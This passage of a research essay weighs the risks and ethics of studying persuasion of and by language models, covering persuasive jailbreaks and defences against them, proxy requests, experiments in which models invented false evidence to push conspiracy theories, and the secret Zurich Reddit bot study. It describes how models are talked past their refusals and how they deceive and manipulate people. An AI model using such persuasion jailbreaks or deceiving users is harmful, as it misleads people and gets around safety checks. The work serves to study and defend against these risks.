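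They also tested several defences on the persuasive prompts. The table shows how often the prompts still succeeded within ten trials, and how the defences affected scores on MT-bench, which rates the general quality of a model's answers out of 10.

| Defence | Success on Llama 2 | Success on GPT-3.5 | Success on GPT-4 | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% | 8.97 |
| Paraphrase the prompt | 34% | 58% | 60% | 7.99 |
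| Split its words into different units | 24% | 62% | 76% | 8.75 |
| Tell the model to resist persuasion | 30% | 12% | 38% | 8.85 |
| Have GPT-4 summarise the prompt first | 22% | 42% | 46% | 6.51 |
| Have a specially trained model summarise it first | 2% | 4% | 2% | 6.65 |

The trained summariser was by far the most effective defence. It removes the persuasive material and passes on the bare request, which the model then usually refuses. On GPT-4 it cut successful requests from 46 out of 50 to one. But the quality score fell by about a quarter, from 8.97 to 6.65, because a summary also removes things that honest users wanted the model to read. Few developers would accept that loss for every user, and summarising only suspicious prompts would require a reliable way to spot them.

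Telling the model to resist persuasion barely reduced the quality of its answers, but attacks still succeeded on 38% of the requests to GPT-4. The paper is inconsistent about which model's quality it measured, since its results table names GPT-4 and its text refers to GPT-3.5. The team also wrote the test prompts before adding the defences. An attacker who knew about a defence could adapt to it, so the real success rates would probably be higher.

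The experiment still shows how research on attacks can help defenders. Building the attack gave the team pairs of persuasive prompts and the plain requests behind them, which it used to train its summariser. The defences also worked against other kinds of jailbreak. For example, the instruction to resist persuasion cut the success rate of a garbled-text attack on GPT-3.5 from 86% to zero. Instructions for causing harm seldom help defenders this much. However, a developer could build the same defence from data that researchers shared privately, so the benefit does not depend on publishing the prompts.

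A complete fix looks unlikely. Persuasion still worked on the newer models that Meincke and colleagues tested, even if the old prompts might not have worked on them. In their framework, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a flaw is superficial or part of a system's foundations. If models learn from human writing to respond to persuasion, this flaw is probably part of their foundations. Zeng and colleagues considered removing persuasive text from the training data but expected this to make models less useful, because persuasion is everywhere in ordinary communication.

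Fixes also cannot reach every copy of an open-weight model. Kapoor and colleagues explain that a developer can stop distributing such a model but cannot withdraw the copies people already have or monitor their use. A technique that works on one of these copies can remain usable, like a recipe, for as long as someone runs that copy. But people with the necessary skill can train the refusals out of an open-weight model, so they don't need to persuade it. The lasting danger therefore comes mostly from users who can run a model but not retrain it.

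The weaknesses that models exploit in people are harder still to repair. Shevlane and Dafoe expected that much misuse of AI would exploit ordinary social habits, which nobody can update like software. They cite criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The fraud worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit that is too useful to give up. A developer can train its model not to write manipulative messages, but anyone who has another model, or who writes the messages themselves, can still use a finding about which messages change voters' minds. Being able to fix a model is therefore a much stronger reason to publish research on persuading models than research on persuading people.

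### An illustrative comparison

A simple calculation shows how these considerations combine. It is only an illustration, with invented quantities apart from the Wharton group's 16 points.

Count the harm that one dangerous text adds as 1 unit. Suppose that a technique raises compliance by 16 percentage points on each of ten subjects, all as dangerous as the subject of the text, and that the same number of people would use it on each subject as would use the text. If the model's answers are as useful as the text, the technique adds

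10 × 0.16 = 1.6 units.

If the answers are only half as useful as the text, the technique adds 0.8 units, which is less than the text adds. On any single subject, the technique adds less because it raises compliance by less than 100 points and the answers are no better than the text. It can add more than the text only by working on many subjects, at least 13 if the answers are half as useful.

The next table starts from the case with ten subjects and half-useful answers, changes one assumption at a time, and shows the harm over two years.

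| Change | Technique | Text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 1 |
| The technique works on 50 subjects | 4 | 1 |
| 90% of its users already knew the technique | 0.08 | 1 |
| 90% of its readers could already find the text | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Developers fix the weakness completely after three months | 0.1 | 1 |
| Developers halve the effect after three months | 0.45 | 1 |

Prior availability changes the ranking only when it differs between the technique and the harmful text. If 90% of users could already get either one, the figures fall to 0.08 for the technique and 0.1 for the text, so the text is still worse. But a paper that reprints a recipe people can already find could easily add less harm than one that reports a new technique.

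Assuming that a model's answers are half as useful as the text may be too generous to the technique's defenders. If the model's ordinary answers were as useful as the text but lost accuracy at the rates Zhu and colleagues measured, the technique would add about 1.07 units on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.48 on Claude Opus 4.6, more than the text adds in both cases. The technique and the text would add the same amount if the answers were 62.5% as useful as the text.

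The 16-point gap is also less reliable than it looks, because it compares single attempts and attackers can try again. If attempts are independent and succeed at the Wharton group's overall rates of 35.3% without persuasion and 51.3% with it, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is about 89% without persuasion and 97% with it. The technique would then add only about 9 points, or 0.4 units. Repetition widens the gap for requests that models rarely grant. If persuasion raised compliance from 1% to 3%, five attempts would increase the gap from 2 points to about 9.

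The assumption that all subjects are equally dangerous matters even more. Suppose the text explains how to do something 100 times as harmful as anything on the other ten subjects. The technique would then have to work on 1,250 ordinary subjects to do as much harm as the text. If the technique also worked on the text's own subject, with the same 16 points and half-useful answers, it would add 8 units there, ten times as much as on the other ten subjects combined. The most important thing to know about the technique is therefore whether it works on that subject, which is also the hardest thing to test safely.

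## Can the technique be studied apart from the harmful content?

Researchers who study how people persuade models can usually separate the technique from the harmful content. They can test a technique on requests whose answers would hurt nobody, and limit how much dangerous text an experiment produces and keeps. These precautions make the results less informative about the most dangerous requests. Separating them is much harder for propaganda, fraud and recruitment, because the persuasive message is itself the harmful content.

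### Choosing a proxy request

A good proxy request has an almost harmless answer that the model still tends to refuse. Many harmless requests are unsuitable because models already comply with them. In an experiment from *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, people told language models how to report die rolls, and some asked for outright cheating. Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of those requests, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 98%, a rate that persuasion could hardly increase.

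Researchers can also make a model refuse a harmless request. The die-roll team added instructions against cheating, and compliance fell. Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse school mathematics. A persuasion study could use either method to test whether a model can be talked out of a rule that protects nobody. But a rule a researcher has just added may be much easier to overturn than one a developer built in through long training.

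The insult in the Wharton pilot needed no artificial rule and was easy to score, because a reply either contains the insult or doesn't. Meincke and colleagues could also publish the model's replies without removing anything dangerous. The proxy is weak because the model may refuse to insult a user for different reasons than it refuses harmful requests. In three of the seven control conversations in their public summary, GPT-4o mini comforted the user, as if asking for an insult meant the user felt low. For four of the seven principles, both versions of the prompt assured the model that the user would not mind.

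That assurance is relevant to a request for an insult, because refusing it protects only the person asking. It would be irrelevant to a request for instructions for making a drug, because refusing that protects people outside the conversation whom the drug could harm. A model could therefore reasonably comply with the first request and refuse the second. The assurances don't explain the pilot's results, since they also appeared in the control prompts.

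The mildly regulated drug in the pilot was closer to the real concern. For the follow-up, Meincke and colleagues chose substances more systematically, taking one of each type of drug from those that models sometimes refused. This rule stopped them from picking whichever substances gave the most striking results, but it also favoured substances that probably have weaker safeguards than the most dangerous ones.

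### From a mild request to a grave one

The Wharton experiments give some idea of how well a proxy predicts the result for a more serious request. On GPT-4o mini, asking for an insult was an excellent proxy for asking about a drug, since persuasion had almost the same effect on both. On GPT-4o, testing only insults would have led researchers to greatly overestimate the effect of persuasion on requests about substances. Where compliance had room to change, persuasion multiplied the odds of getting an insult by more than ten, but the odds of getting an answer about a substance by only about 1.1. The prompts were written for the smaller model, which may partly explain the difference, but researchers still can't assume that a proxy that works on one model will work on another.

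GPT-4o's refusals did not match the seriousness of the requests either. In the same cases, it refused nearly all plain requests for insults but only about a third of those about substances. It can therefore be harder to get a model to comply with a mild request than a serious one, so a technique that fails on a mild proxy may still be dangerous.

Predictions also depend on how researchers express the effect. In the follow-up, the overall increase was 16 percentage points, which multiplied the odds by about 1.93. If a model answers some grave request 1% of the time, adding 16 points gives a predicted rate of 17%, while multiplying the odds gives 1.9%. Comparing substances with different starting rates could show which rule fits better, but the group's public summary does not break the results down by substance.

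Neither rule accounts for separate safeguards. A developer may have a filter that checks only for a few dangerous subjects, and a proxy request would never trigger it. If the filter stopped 95% of the model's answers to the grave request, the two predictions would fall to about 0.9% and 0.1%. Persuasion might not affect the filter at all, since it can check what an answer contains without considering how the user asked for it.

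Developers also protect the same subjects to different degrees. Kowal, Timm and colleagues found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for extreme positions, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly any request without a jailbreak. A milder topic might not have revealed that difference.

A series of increasingly serious proxies would be more informative than a single one. If a technique's effect stayed about the same as the requests became more serious, researchers would have some reason to expect a similar effect on slightly more serious requests. If the effect shrank, they could stop without testing anything worse. Neither pattern would show what happens once a request triggers a separate safeguard, so someone would still have to test the most serious requests directly or accept not knowing whether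 the technique works on them.

### Scoring an answer without keeping it

Even with a well-chosen request, researchers have to check whether the model really answered, not just whether it refused, because a model can agree to help and then write nothing useful. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* counted only the most harmful answers as successes, so every successful attack produced a highly harmful text.

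A scale that includes partial compliance can reduce this problem. The headline rates in the Wharton follow-up included vague answers, so a team that wanted only those rates could stop the model once it named the ingredients. The team would get nearly the same figures while generating much less of the dangerous text, but it could not tell a vague answer from a complete one.

Stopping early can make the measurement wrong because a model may open with a warning and then comply. A team that read only the first sentence would score that model as safe. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, counted a refusal only if the model stated its ethical objection, declined, and kept to that position for the whole conversation, even when the user persisted.

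Researchers can also stop after the first success, as Zeng and colleagues did in their second experiment. Each model therefore produced at most one top-scoring answer per request, or 50 in all. But this design doesn't measure how often a single attempt succeeds, and a controlled comparison like Wharton's needs that rate.

Redaction happens after the model has written an answer, so it protects only the reader. Zeng and colleagues blanked out names, links and technical terms in the answers they printed, and for legal and ethical reasons they gave no examples for the category of harm to children. But their first experiment had run 2,400 prompts in that category. If merely possessing an answer could be illegal or dangerous, researchers have to take precautions before the model writes it.

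They can also delete most answers after scoring and keep only enough to check the automated grader. The human check in the Wharton follow-up covered one conversation in 1,800, and a more thorough check would still need less than 0.7% of the total. If a grader makes mistakes about 10% of the time, a random sample of about 860 conversations is enough to estimate its error rate to within two percentage points. A team could choose the sample in advance, restrict access to it, and delete everything else as soon as it is scored.

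Meincke and colleagues do not say in their public summary whether they kept the answers. Deleting them would have prevented anyone from rescoring the full set with a better grader, and might not have removed every copy, since the companies that run the tested models and the grader may keep records.

### Does a technique work equally well on every subject?

A proxy is most useful if a technique works about equally well whatever the request, but the first of the 2024 experiments suggests that the effect depends on the subject. Zeng and colleagues found that one technique did well on requests for unlicensed legal advice but worse on political campaigning, while another did the reverse. They suggest that models resisted requests involving hatred and violence better than those involving fraud because existing guidelines on toxic language clearly define hatred and violence, whereas fraud is harder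 to define.

The general pattern is more convincing than the results for individual combinations. The experiment paired 14 categories with 40 techniques and tested each of the 560 combinations with 60 prompts. If a combination's true success rate were 30%, chance alone could easily produce a result from 18% to 42%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 60 prompts were only three requests, each worded 20 ways. Among 560 combinations, some would look unusually strong or weak by luck. Three requests also can't represent everything people might ask about political campaigning.

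The Wharton follow-up seems to suggest the opposite, since persuasion raised compliance for the six substances even though their starting rates were very different. But Meincke and colleagues report this for persuasion as a whole, and an average can hide large differences between techniques. If one technique added 30 points on the first substance and 5 on the second, and another did the opposite, the average increase would be 17.5 points for both substances.

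The six substances were also much more alike than the 14 categories, since every request in the follow-up asked for help with chemistry. The result gives some reason to expect that persuasion that works for requests about one regulated drug will work to some extent for another, but it is little evidence about fraud. The Wharton tests on GPT-4o compared two very different subjects, insults and substances, and the effects differed enormously. Together, the experiments suggest that results carry over reasonably well between similar requests but poorly between different kinds.

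The subject of a conversation also affects how models persuade people. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), a study of everyday conversations, found that logical appeals were the most common technique when models discussed marketing or politics, or gave simple explanations. In conversations about mental health, logical appeals were much less common, and models relied more on emotion and encouragement. Nobody had asked the models to be persuasive, so researchers could observe the techniques without making a harmful request. But a study of models in political discussions would give a misleading picture of how they influence someone in distress.

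These differences between subjects make proxy research both less dangerous and less useful. If success with an insult is a poor predictor of success with a weapon, publishing the insult result helps neither attackers nor developers much in the weapon case. A study that predicts the dangerous case well is more valuable to both.

### When the message is the harm

Researchers can leave the dangerous facts out of a recipe, but a fraudster's message may not contain any. Zeng and colleagues blanked out the technical terms in an answer about explosives, but they printed in full a short social media post in which GPT-4 encouraged reckless behaviour. The post had no dangerous facts to remove, and cutting its persuasive parts would have left almost nothing.

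El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from persuasion. *Outcome harm* results from the persuasion, such as lost money or an injury. *Process harm* is the damage that manipulation does to a person's ability to make their own decisions, whatever happens afterwards. In their scheme, manipulation always involves process harm and rational persuasion does not, but either can lead to outcome harm. For example, good arguments for a healthier diet could lead someone to develop an eating disorder.

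Outcome harm is hard to judge from a text. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that advice to count calories may help one person and endanger another who is already underweight. They recommend concentrating on process harm, partly because it is easier to recognise in the message itself. They also argue that manipulation tends to produce bad outcomes, because it makes people less able to choose well, and that technology companies have mostly concentrated on outcomes.

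Process harm requires a person whose reasoning the message interferes with. If a model writes a manipulative message and only another program reads it, nobody has yet suffered either kind of harm, but somebody could send the text to a person later. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, score whether a model attempts to persuade rather than whether it succeeds. This avoids exposing participants to the messages but still generates them.

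### Simulated victims and harmless goals

Liu and colleagues used simulated people for a more detailed study. Their test, PersuSafety, contains 472 unethical persuasion tasks, such as financial scams and spreading misinformation, at three levels of harmfulness. Another 100 tasks have ethically neutral goals. A language model drafted the tasks, and human reviewers removed the implausible ones.

In each test, one model played the persuader and another, usually GPT-4o, played the target. Only the persuader was given the goal and the true facts of the situation. The conversation could last up to 15 turns and ended early if the target agreed to the request. Human annotators checked whether the persuader had refused the task. If it had not, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored its use of 15 unethical strategies, from 0 for absent to 2 for clearly present. People who checked these scores found 92.6% of them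 accurate.

Most of the eight models failed to refuse consistently. Mistral 7B accepted most of the unethical tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of them. But when Claude accepted a task, it used unethical strategies more heavily than most of the other models. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model's refusals don't predict how it will behave once it has accepted a task.

Each model's strategy score covers only the tasks it accepted, which weakens this comparison. Claude's score comes from a small and possibly unusual selection, while Mistral's comes from nearly the whole set. Claude also graded its own conversations. The neutral tasks partly address the selection problem, since a model has little reason to refuse them. On those tasks, Claude scored 1.29 for manipulative emotional appeals and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.47, so differences in refusal probably don't explain the whole result.

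The neutral tasks also come close to separating technique from harmful content, because experimenters can use them to observe a good deal of manipulation in pursuit of harmless goals. When Liu and colleagues told the persuader about the target's psychological weaknesses, Claude's score for manipulative emotional appeals rose from 1.29 to 1.77, and its score for guilt-tripping from 0.70 to 1.28. Llama's score for emotional appeals rose from 0.47 to 1.07.

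Researchers who used only neutral tasks, however, would seriously underestimate how often these models deceive. The average score for deceptive information was 1.81 out of 2 on the unethical tasks but much lower on the neutral ones. A harmless request may succeed without the lie that a scam usually requires.

Outside pressure made a smaller difference. On the neutral tasks, GPT-4o's average score for unethical strategies was 0.24 under normal conditions and 0.29 under pressures such as deadlines or penalties for failure. The 45% increase that Liu and colleagues emphasise for targets who avoid conflict was a rise from 0.22 to only 0.32 on a scale that goes up to 2.

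Simulated targets protect people but are less realistic. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o personalities such as "gullible" and "resilient", and found that persuaders did worst against the resilient one. That may show how GPT-4o plays a resilient character rather than how resilient people behave. Claude, one of the persuaders, also judged how persuasive the conversations were. It ranked itself first, averaging 3.78 out of 5 against 3.67 for GPT-4o. Without human targets, we can't tell whether either model would have persuaded real people.

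Simulating the victim doesn't remove the harmful text either. A successful test can produce a complete scam conversation aimed at a particular kind of vulnerable person, and someone could reuse that conversation on real people.

### A large collection of persuasive attacks

Kao, Panasyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems*, deliberately produced harmful persuasive text on a large scale. They collected 972 press releases from ten American defence, intelligence and research agencies. GPT-4, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 then attacked each one using 23 persuasion techniques, in the form of both a press statement and a social media post. That made

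972 × 23 × 3 × 2 = 134,136 attacks.

The techniques, which include appeals to fear, false dilemmas and name-calling, came from an existing list for a research competition, but the attacks were new. Kao and colleagues wanted to help organisations prepare for such messages, so they counted words associated with care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity to see which moral values the attacks appealed to. GPT-4 and Gemma 2 used words about care most, while Llama 3.1 used words about loyalty most.

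Counting words shows what the models wrote about, but not whether readers would believe it. It also doesn't establish outcome harm, since an attack on a misleading press release could leave readers better informed. Process harm is more likely, because several of the techniques misrepresent an opponent's position or distract from it. Defenders need examples of these distortions to recognise them, so leaving out the harmful content would have defeated the purpose.

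However, Kao and colleagues could have invented agencies and press releases instead of using real organisations. The same techniques would then have produced texts that were hard to use against anyone. The attacks would probably have been less realistic, because models have no information about an invented agency's history, but they might still have been adequate for counting moral words.

*When helpfulness backfires* uses a cleverer proxy for medical misinformation. It asked models for a persuasive letter telling people that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that they should take the generic version instead. The two are the same drug, so a model that knows this should be able to see that the letter makes no sense. The request tests whether a model will write persuasive falsehoods about medicine, but a reader who followed the letter would take the same drug under another name. The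 letter could still frighten people or damage a company.

Researchers can avoid writing new persuasive messages by analysing existing ones. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) studied persuasion in existing conversations using probes, simple classifiers that detect patterns in a model's internal activity. The paper described the risks as minimal because the work did not involve building a model to generate persuasive text or creating a new collection of it. But it warned that its findings on how persuasion strategies interact with personality could help someone target people with particular psychological profiles.

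## When may a study use a model to persuade or manipulate people?

Researchers can reasonably use a model to persuade or even mislead people if the participants have agreed to take part, the likely harm is mild, and the researchers correct any false beliefs before participants leave. Informed consent is harder to get in studies of manipulation, because the manipulation may not work on people who know exactly what to expect.

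### What researchers owe participants

The bioethicist Samia Hurst argues in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that anyone who takes part in a study provides a service, and so has to be told about the risks even when they are low. Besides getting consent beforehand, researchers who deceive participants owe them a debriefing, which explains what really happened, and a correction of anything false that the study led them to believe. A debriefing alone may not be enough, since a person can learn that a chatbot lied and still partly believe what it said.

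The deception should go no further than the research question requires, and participants should be free to stop partway through. Researchers should also exclude anyone the experiment could seriously hurt. For example, a study of persuasive diet advice should not recruit people with eating disorders.

Fully informed consent can spoil a study of manipulation. If a consent form said that a chatbot would invent evidence for a particular conspiracy theory, many participants would discount what it told them. The experiment would then measure how people react to a lie they expect, whereas ordinary users get no warning. Researchers avoid this problem by warning participants only in general terms, withholding one fact, telling a cover story that they later correct, or using software in place of people.

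### Arguing people into conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) used the general warning. They told participants in the consent statement that information in the study might not be accurate, which is much weaker than saying that a chatbot may deliberately lie to them. Participants did know that they were talking to an AI.

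The paper, which first appeared in January 2026 and was revised in July, covers four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 went on to discuss the theory with a language model, typically for five to ten minutes, and then rate their belief again. The team instructed the model to argue for the theory with half of them and against it with the other half.

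The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its refusals trained out, and the second used the standard GPT-4o. The third also used the standard model, but the team told it to make only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth assigned people at random to one of four newer models. In every experiment except the third, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the team told each model to argue *for* the theory.

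| Model | Conversations in which it tried | Claims that were false | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, refusals trained out | 97% | 26.5% | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 97% | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 85% | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

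When the models argued *against* the theories, belief fell by 12.1, 12.9 and 11.0 points in the first three experiments, and by between 17 and 25 points with Claude, Grok and Gemini. So in the first two experiments, GPT-4o was on average about as good at misleading people as at informing them. But in the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

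GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow its instructions and argued against the conspiracy theories, so belief fell even in the group that the team meant to mislead. Among the models that followed their instructions, a higher share of false claims did not mean more persuasion. About nine in ten of Gemini's claims were false, compared with four in ten of Claude's, but Claude had the larger effect.

The accuracy rule cut the effect of arguing for a theory by nearly two-thirds, from 11.9 points to 4.6, and made little difference to the effect of arguing against one. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory as instructed. This happened about 15% of the time, often because the model began setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. But their figures suggest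 that these conversations explain less than half of the drop. Even when the model did argue for the theory, its effect was only about 7.6 points, or 64% of the standard model's, and this weaker effect accounts for 4.3 of the 7.3 points lost.

An accuracy rule is therefore a useful but incomplete safeguard in a persuasion experiment. The model could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, a practice known as paltering. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations in the second experiment, belief in the conspiracy theory rose by 11.5 points.

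### How well did the correction work?

Everyone who heard the case for a conspiracy theory received a two-stage correction. They first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood. They then had a second conversation with a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript of the first and instructions to rebut each false claim in it.

Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, so the average participant left 5.8 and 3.2 points less convinced, respectively, than on arrival. This is an unusually good result for a study that set out to mislead people, and few critics could reasonably ask for a more thorough procedure.

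The correction may not have fully undone the effect of the lies. People who heard only the case against their theory ended up 12 or 13 points below where they started, and those whom the model first misled and then corrected remained 6 to 10 points more credulous by comparison. The two groups had different conversations, which could also explain the gap. Participants also gave their final rating right after being told that they had probably heard false claims, when it was fairly obvious which answer the researchers wanted. That rating can't show what they believed a month later.

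In the first experiment, when the chatbot argued for one conspiracy theory, participants' belief in others that the conversation had not touched on also increased, and their trust in AI rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The team measured both effects before the debriefing but not after it. Learning that the chatbot had lied presumably reduced that trust, perhaps to below its starting level.

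The paper says every participant in these groups completed the correction before leaving. It also mentions dropouts after random assignment, and anyone who closed the browser between the persuasive conversation and the correction would have missed the correction. If 5% of the roughly 2,000 people assigned to hear the case for a conspiracy theory did this, about 100 would have left without the correction. A team could reduce this number by sending the correction to everyone who starts the persuasive conversation, even if they don't finish.

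### How many people, and which ones?

A study should deceive no more people than its question requires. In the first experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the rise in belief ran from 12.2 to 15.1 points. With a quarter as many participants, it would have been about twice as wide, from roughly 10.7 to 16.5, and would still have clearly shown that a model can talk people into a conspiracy theory. The team also wanted to know whether misleading people is as easy as informing them. The two effects differed by 1.5 points, with an interval from −1.0 to 4.0, which a quarter of the sample would have widened to about −3.4 to 6.5. This comparison justified the larger sample, but a team that only wanted to show the danger could have misled far fewer people.

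Deciding whom to exclude is harder. Costello and colleagues estimated how far the model could move different people by adding its expected effects in each direction. The total was 17.5 points for the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 for the most movable quarter. People who trusted AI more moved further, while age, religion and politics made no reliable difference. A team that excluded the elderly, for example, would probably miss most of the susceptible people it was trying to protect.

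A better screen would remove the people whom manipulators could most easily exploit, so the experiments would underestimate the danger to those people. Google DeepMind's team accepted a version of this limitation when it left attempts to exploit vulnerable people to future work.

The MIT committee that oversees research on people deemed these four experiments exempt, a status for studies that it decides do not need full review. The paper does not explain the committee's reasoning further, and the decision may well have followed the rules. But it is odd to exempt a project that tuned a model to stop refusing and then told it to lie to people.

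### Cover stories and undisclosed partners

The Google DeepMind experiments used cover stories. Akbulut and colleagues told participants in the finance study that they were testing an AI investment platform, and those in the health study that they were testing an AI health platform. The investment funds and nutritional supplements were made up. In the public policy study, participants could donate part of a promised bonus to a local civic organisation. They believed these organisations were partners in the research, but the organisations did not exist.

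Invented products limit the harm, since participants cannot lose their savings in a fund or fall ill from a supplement that does not exist. They also make the deception more elaborate, and a participant who agreed to test a health app has not obviously agreed to an experiment on manipulation. In the policy study, the researchers also barred participants from leaving the browser window so that they could not look up the organisations. This kept the cover story intact, but it probably made the model look somewhat more effective, because checking a claim elsewhere is one of the main ways people protect themselves from manipulation.

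At the end, participants watched a video, read an explanation and had to take a quiz on it. The quiz is sensible because people in paid online studies have an incentive to click through a page of text. However, it tests whether they understood the deception, not whether their opinions had returned to where they were. Lasting changes of opinion about the invented funds and supplements matter little, but the policies were real, and participants had heard a one-sided case about them.

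In the policy study, the model used at least one of eight manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when explicitly instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when given only a hidden goal. Another language model counted the tactics. The explicit instructions made no significant difference to what people believed or did, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change toward the model's goal. In the finance and health studies, explicit instructions had a larger effect than a hidden goal alone on some belief measures.

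Before the experiment, nobody knew whether telling the model to manipulate people would make it more effective. Given these results, later studies of how far a model can shift opinions on public policy have less reason to include that condition, since it exposes people to more manipulation without clearly improving what the study can detect.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) obtained participants' consent to the research and withheld only whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The study, by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, compared models with crowd workers, championship debaters and professional fundraisers over 18,978 conversations. An Oxford ethics committee and the institute's own research board approved it. Participants could end a conversation after their second exchange.

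The models beat every group of people. Their advantage over elite debaters was 4.6 points on a 100-point scale, and it disappeared when the researchers slowed a model to human typing speed and shortened its messages. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, talking to the model raised donations by 21 pence on average, and talking to the fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence. This money was real, unlike the donations in the DeepMind study, but participants could lose no more than £1 each, and their donations went to a charity they might well have chosen anyway.

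Withholding the partner's identity seems a milder deception than inventing a company, but the models also made false claims, and participants were bad at noticing them. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied. Inaccurate claims also changed minds about as well as accurate ones. Researchers can leave participants misinformed without intending to deceive them, so they need to check what their model said and correct any false claims.

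### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part. They ran dozens of AI bots on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue with it. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the bots made more than a thousand comments and posed as, among others, a trauma counsellor, a sexual assault survivor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

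The researchers eventually told the forum's moderators about the study, describing this as part of a "disclosure step" (Ho, 2025). The moderators informed the forum's 3.8 million users on 26 April 2025.

The moderators' announcement, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, accuses the team of switching partway through the experiment to arguments personalised to each user, without first consulting the university. The university's ethics commission had authorised arguments based on values. The commission had also made recommendations that the researchers did not follow, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025).

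The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, but Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that it stood by its approval. These positions are consistent if the commission approved one experiment and the team ran another. The case also shows that approval offers little protection when researchers can change the design and nobody monitors them.

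Reddit's top lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and announced formal legal demands. The company removed the accounts. It told Research Live that it had identified most of them before the researchers came forward and had since improved its detection tools (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). The researchers decided not to publish their results.

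The researchers argued that the subject mattered enough to justify the study "even if it meant disobeying the rules", according to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. This defence has some merit. The users had, in a sense, asked for persuasion, and a hidden experiment on a real forum would address critics' complaint that paid volunteers in an artificial laboratory chat are nothing like people arguing online.

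But the users had asked to be persuaded by other people, not by software with an invented biography. Users can weigh a stranger's argument, but they can't check a stranger's account of being raped, and they tend to respond to it with sympathy rather than scrutiny. The team also could not control who read the bots' comments, so it could not screen out children or survivors of assault, or be sure that every reader would later learn the comments were fake.

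The Zurich team and Hackenburg and colleagues both hid the AI from the people it talked to, but only Hackenburg's participants had consented to a study. The Zurich team could have recruited willing users and still hidden the AI's identity from them. The experiment would have been somewhat less realistic, because volunteers know that somebody is watching. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the Zurich experiment unethical but still support experiments of public importance, which seems right.

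The level of ethics review did not closely match how researchers treated participants. A commission reviewed the Zurich project, while the conspiracy experiments, which gave participants a warning and a two-stage correction, were exempt.

### Testing the attempt without a human target

Some persuasion is too dangerous to test on people, such as a chatbot trying to recruit participants into a terrorist group, and no debriefing could make it acceptable. For topics like this, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) scored only the model's attempts to persuade, using the Attempt to Persuade Eval they present in *It's the Thought that Counts*. The test comes from the research organisation FAR.AI, and several of the researchers also worked on the conspiracy experiments.

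The test has 600 topics in six categories, ranging from harmless facts and opinions through conspiracy theories to acts such as torture and mass murder. Researchers instruct the model under test to persuade a user of a statement. GPT-4o plays the user, who starts out sceptical, with a belief in the statement of 0 to 20 out of 100. Another copy of GPT-4o judges whether each of the model's messages is an attempt to persuade, and a smaller model checks for refusals. A standard conversation lasts three rounds.

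Most models tried to persuade at least some of the time, even on the most harmful topics. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 30% of cases. GPT-4o attempted persuasion on 59 of the 100 most harmful topics but refused every direct request for help with the same 100 acts. Its developer had evidently trained it not to assist with crimes but had done much less to stop it from encouraging them. After the researchers trained away GPT-4o's safeguards, its refusal rate on these topics fell from 9–39%, depending on the type of act, to 2% or less.

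A finding like this can lead to a fix even though the study persuaded no one. Kowal and colleagues told Google about the Gemini results, and a later version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme positions. But Gemini 3 Pro readily agreed to such requests in the group's follow-up, so the improvement did not last into the next generation.

The judge is reasonably reliable for yes-or-no verdicts, which matched the majority view of three human raters 84% of the time, and 77% of the time on the most harmful topics. The sample deliberately included many unusual cases and left out plain refusals, so agreement on ordinary conversations may be higher. The judge's accuracy fell sharply when the team asked for finer gradations of persuasive strength, to about 2% on a 100-point scale.

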